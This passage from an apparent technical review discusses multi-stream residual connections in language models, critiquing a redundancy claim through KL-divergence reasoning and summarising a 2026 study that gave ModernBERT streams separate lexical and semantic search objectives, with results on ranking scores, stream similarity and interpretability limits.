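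Peng and colleagues also conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant because restoring either one undoes most of the damage, but the figures alone don't establish this. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each add 1 to the same logit, removing both does about four times as much damage as removing one. Restoring either stream then recovers about 75%, even though neither duplicates the other. Later modules can also change their outputs when a stream is missing, as they do in the self-repair of single-stream models, so a high recovery may partly reflect those changes.

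### Giving streams different objectives

All these models trained their streams towards one shared goal, which did not particularly encourage the streams to specialise. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) encouraged specialisation by assigning different streams to different tasks. They added two or four streams to ModernBERT, an existing text encoder, and trained all its weights for two kinds of search. One matches the words in a query with those in a document, and the other matches their overall meaning. In the specialised models, each task used its own half of the streams after the last layer. In the control models, both tasks used the average of all the streams.

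Specialisation improved search results. The average ranking score over 13 datasets, out of a maximum of 1, rose from 0.431 to 0.449 with two streams and from 0.441 to 0.453 with four. A larger version of ModernBERT also improved. The four-stream models gained just as much when the researchers retrained them without any mixing, so the gain came from the read and write weights.

The streams separated only near the end of the network. In the two-stream model, their cosine similarity fell to about 0.3 at the last of 22 layers, while the control's streams stayed nearly the same throughout. In the four-stream model, streams that served the same task still had a similarity of 0.99, so the model effectively had two kinds of stream rather than four. CKA stayed close to 1 in all layers and did not detect the separation.

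Even in the last layers, where the streams held different contents, the two tasks shared modules. The final feed-forward sublayer placed roughly 80% of its read weight on the word-matching streams and 75% of its write weight on the meaning-matching ones. A change in a word-matching stream can therefore pass through this sublayer and alter the result of the meaning-matching task.

This separation helps little with inspecting a single module. For a sublayer near the output, the write weights show roughly how much of its direct effect goes to each task, but the direct effect is a small part of its downstream effect. The weights don't distinguish between attention heads or show what any module detects. In the earlier layers, where a module's write can affect the most other modules, the specialised models behaved much like the controls. Agarwal and colleagues did not test descriptions of single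 modules.
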